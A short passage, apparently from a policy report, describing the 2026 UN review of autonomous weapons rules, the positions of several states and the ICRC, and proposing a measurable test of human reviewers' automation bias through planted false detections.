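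The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, presenting the report in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, listed human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but no numerical standard. At the same meeting, Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Türkiye had already stated, according to another UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards.

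The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to develop an instrument within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once, which 163 of them had called for in a UN resolution the month before.

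A short, measurable rule could require each armed force to plant a minimum number of false detections every month, set a maximum share of them that reviewers may accept, and have someone outside the targeting cell check the result. Neither the declaration's provision on automation bias nor the draft clause of May 2025 contains any of these requirements, and a force can comply with "as much as possible" without counting its reviewers' mistakes.
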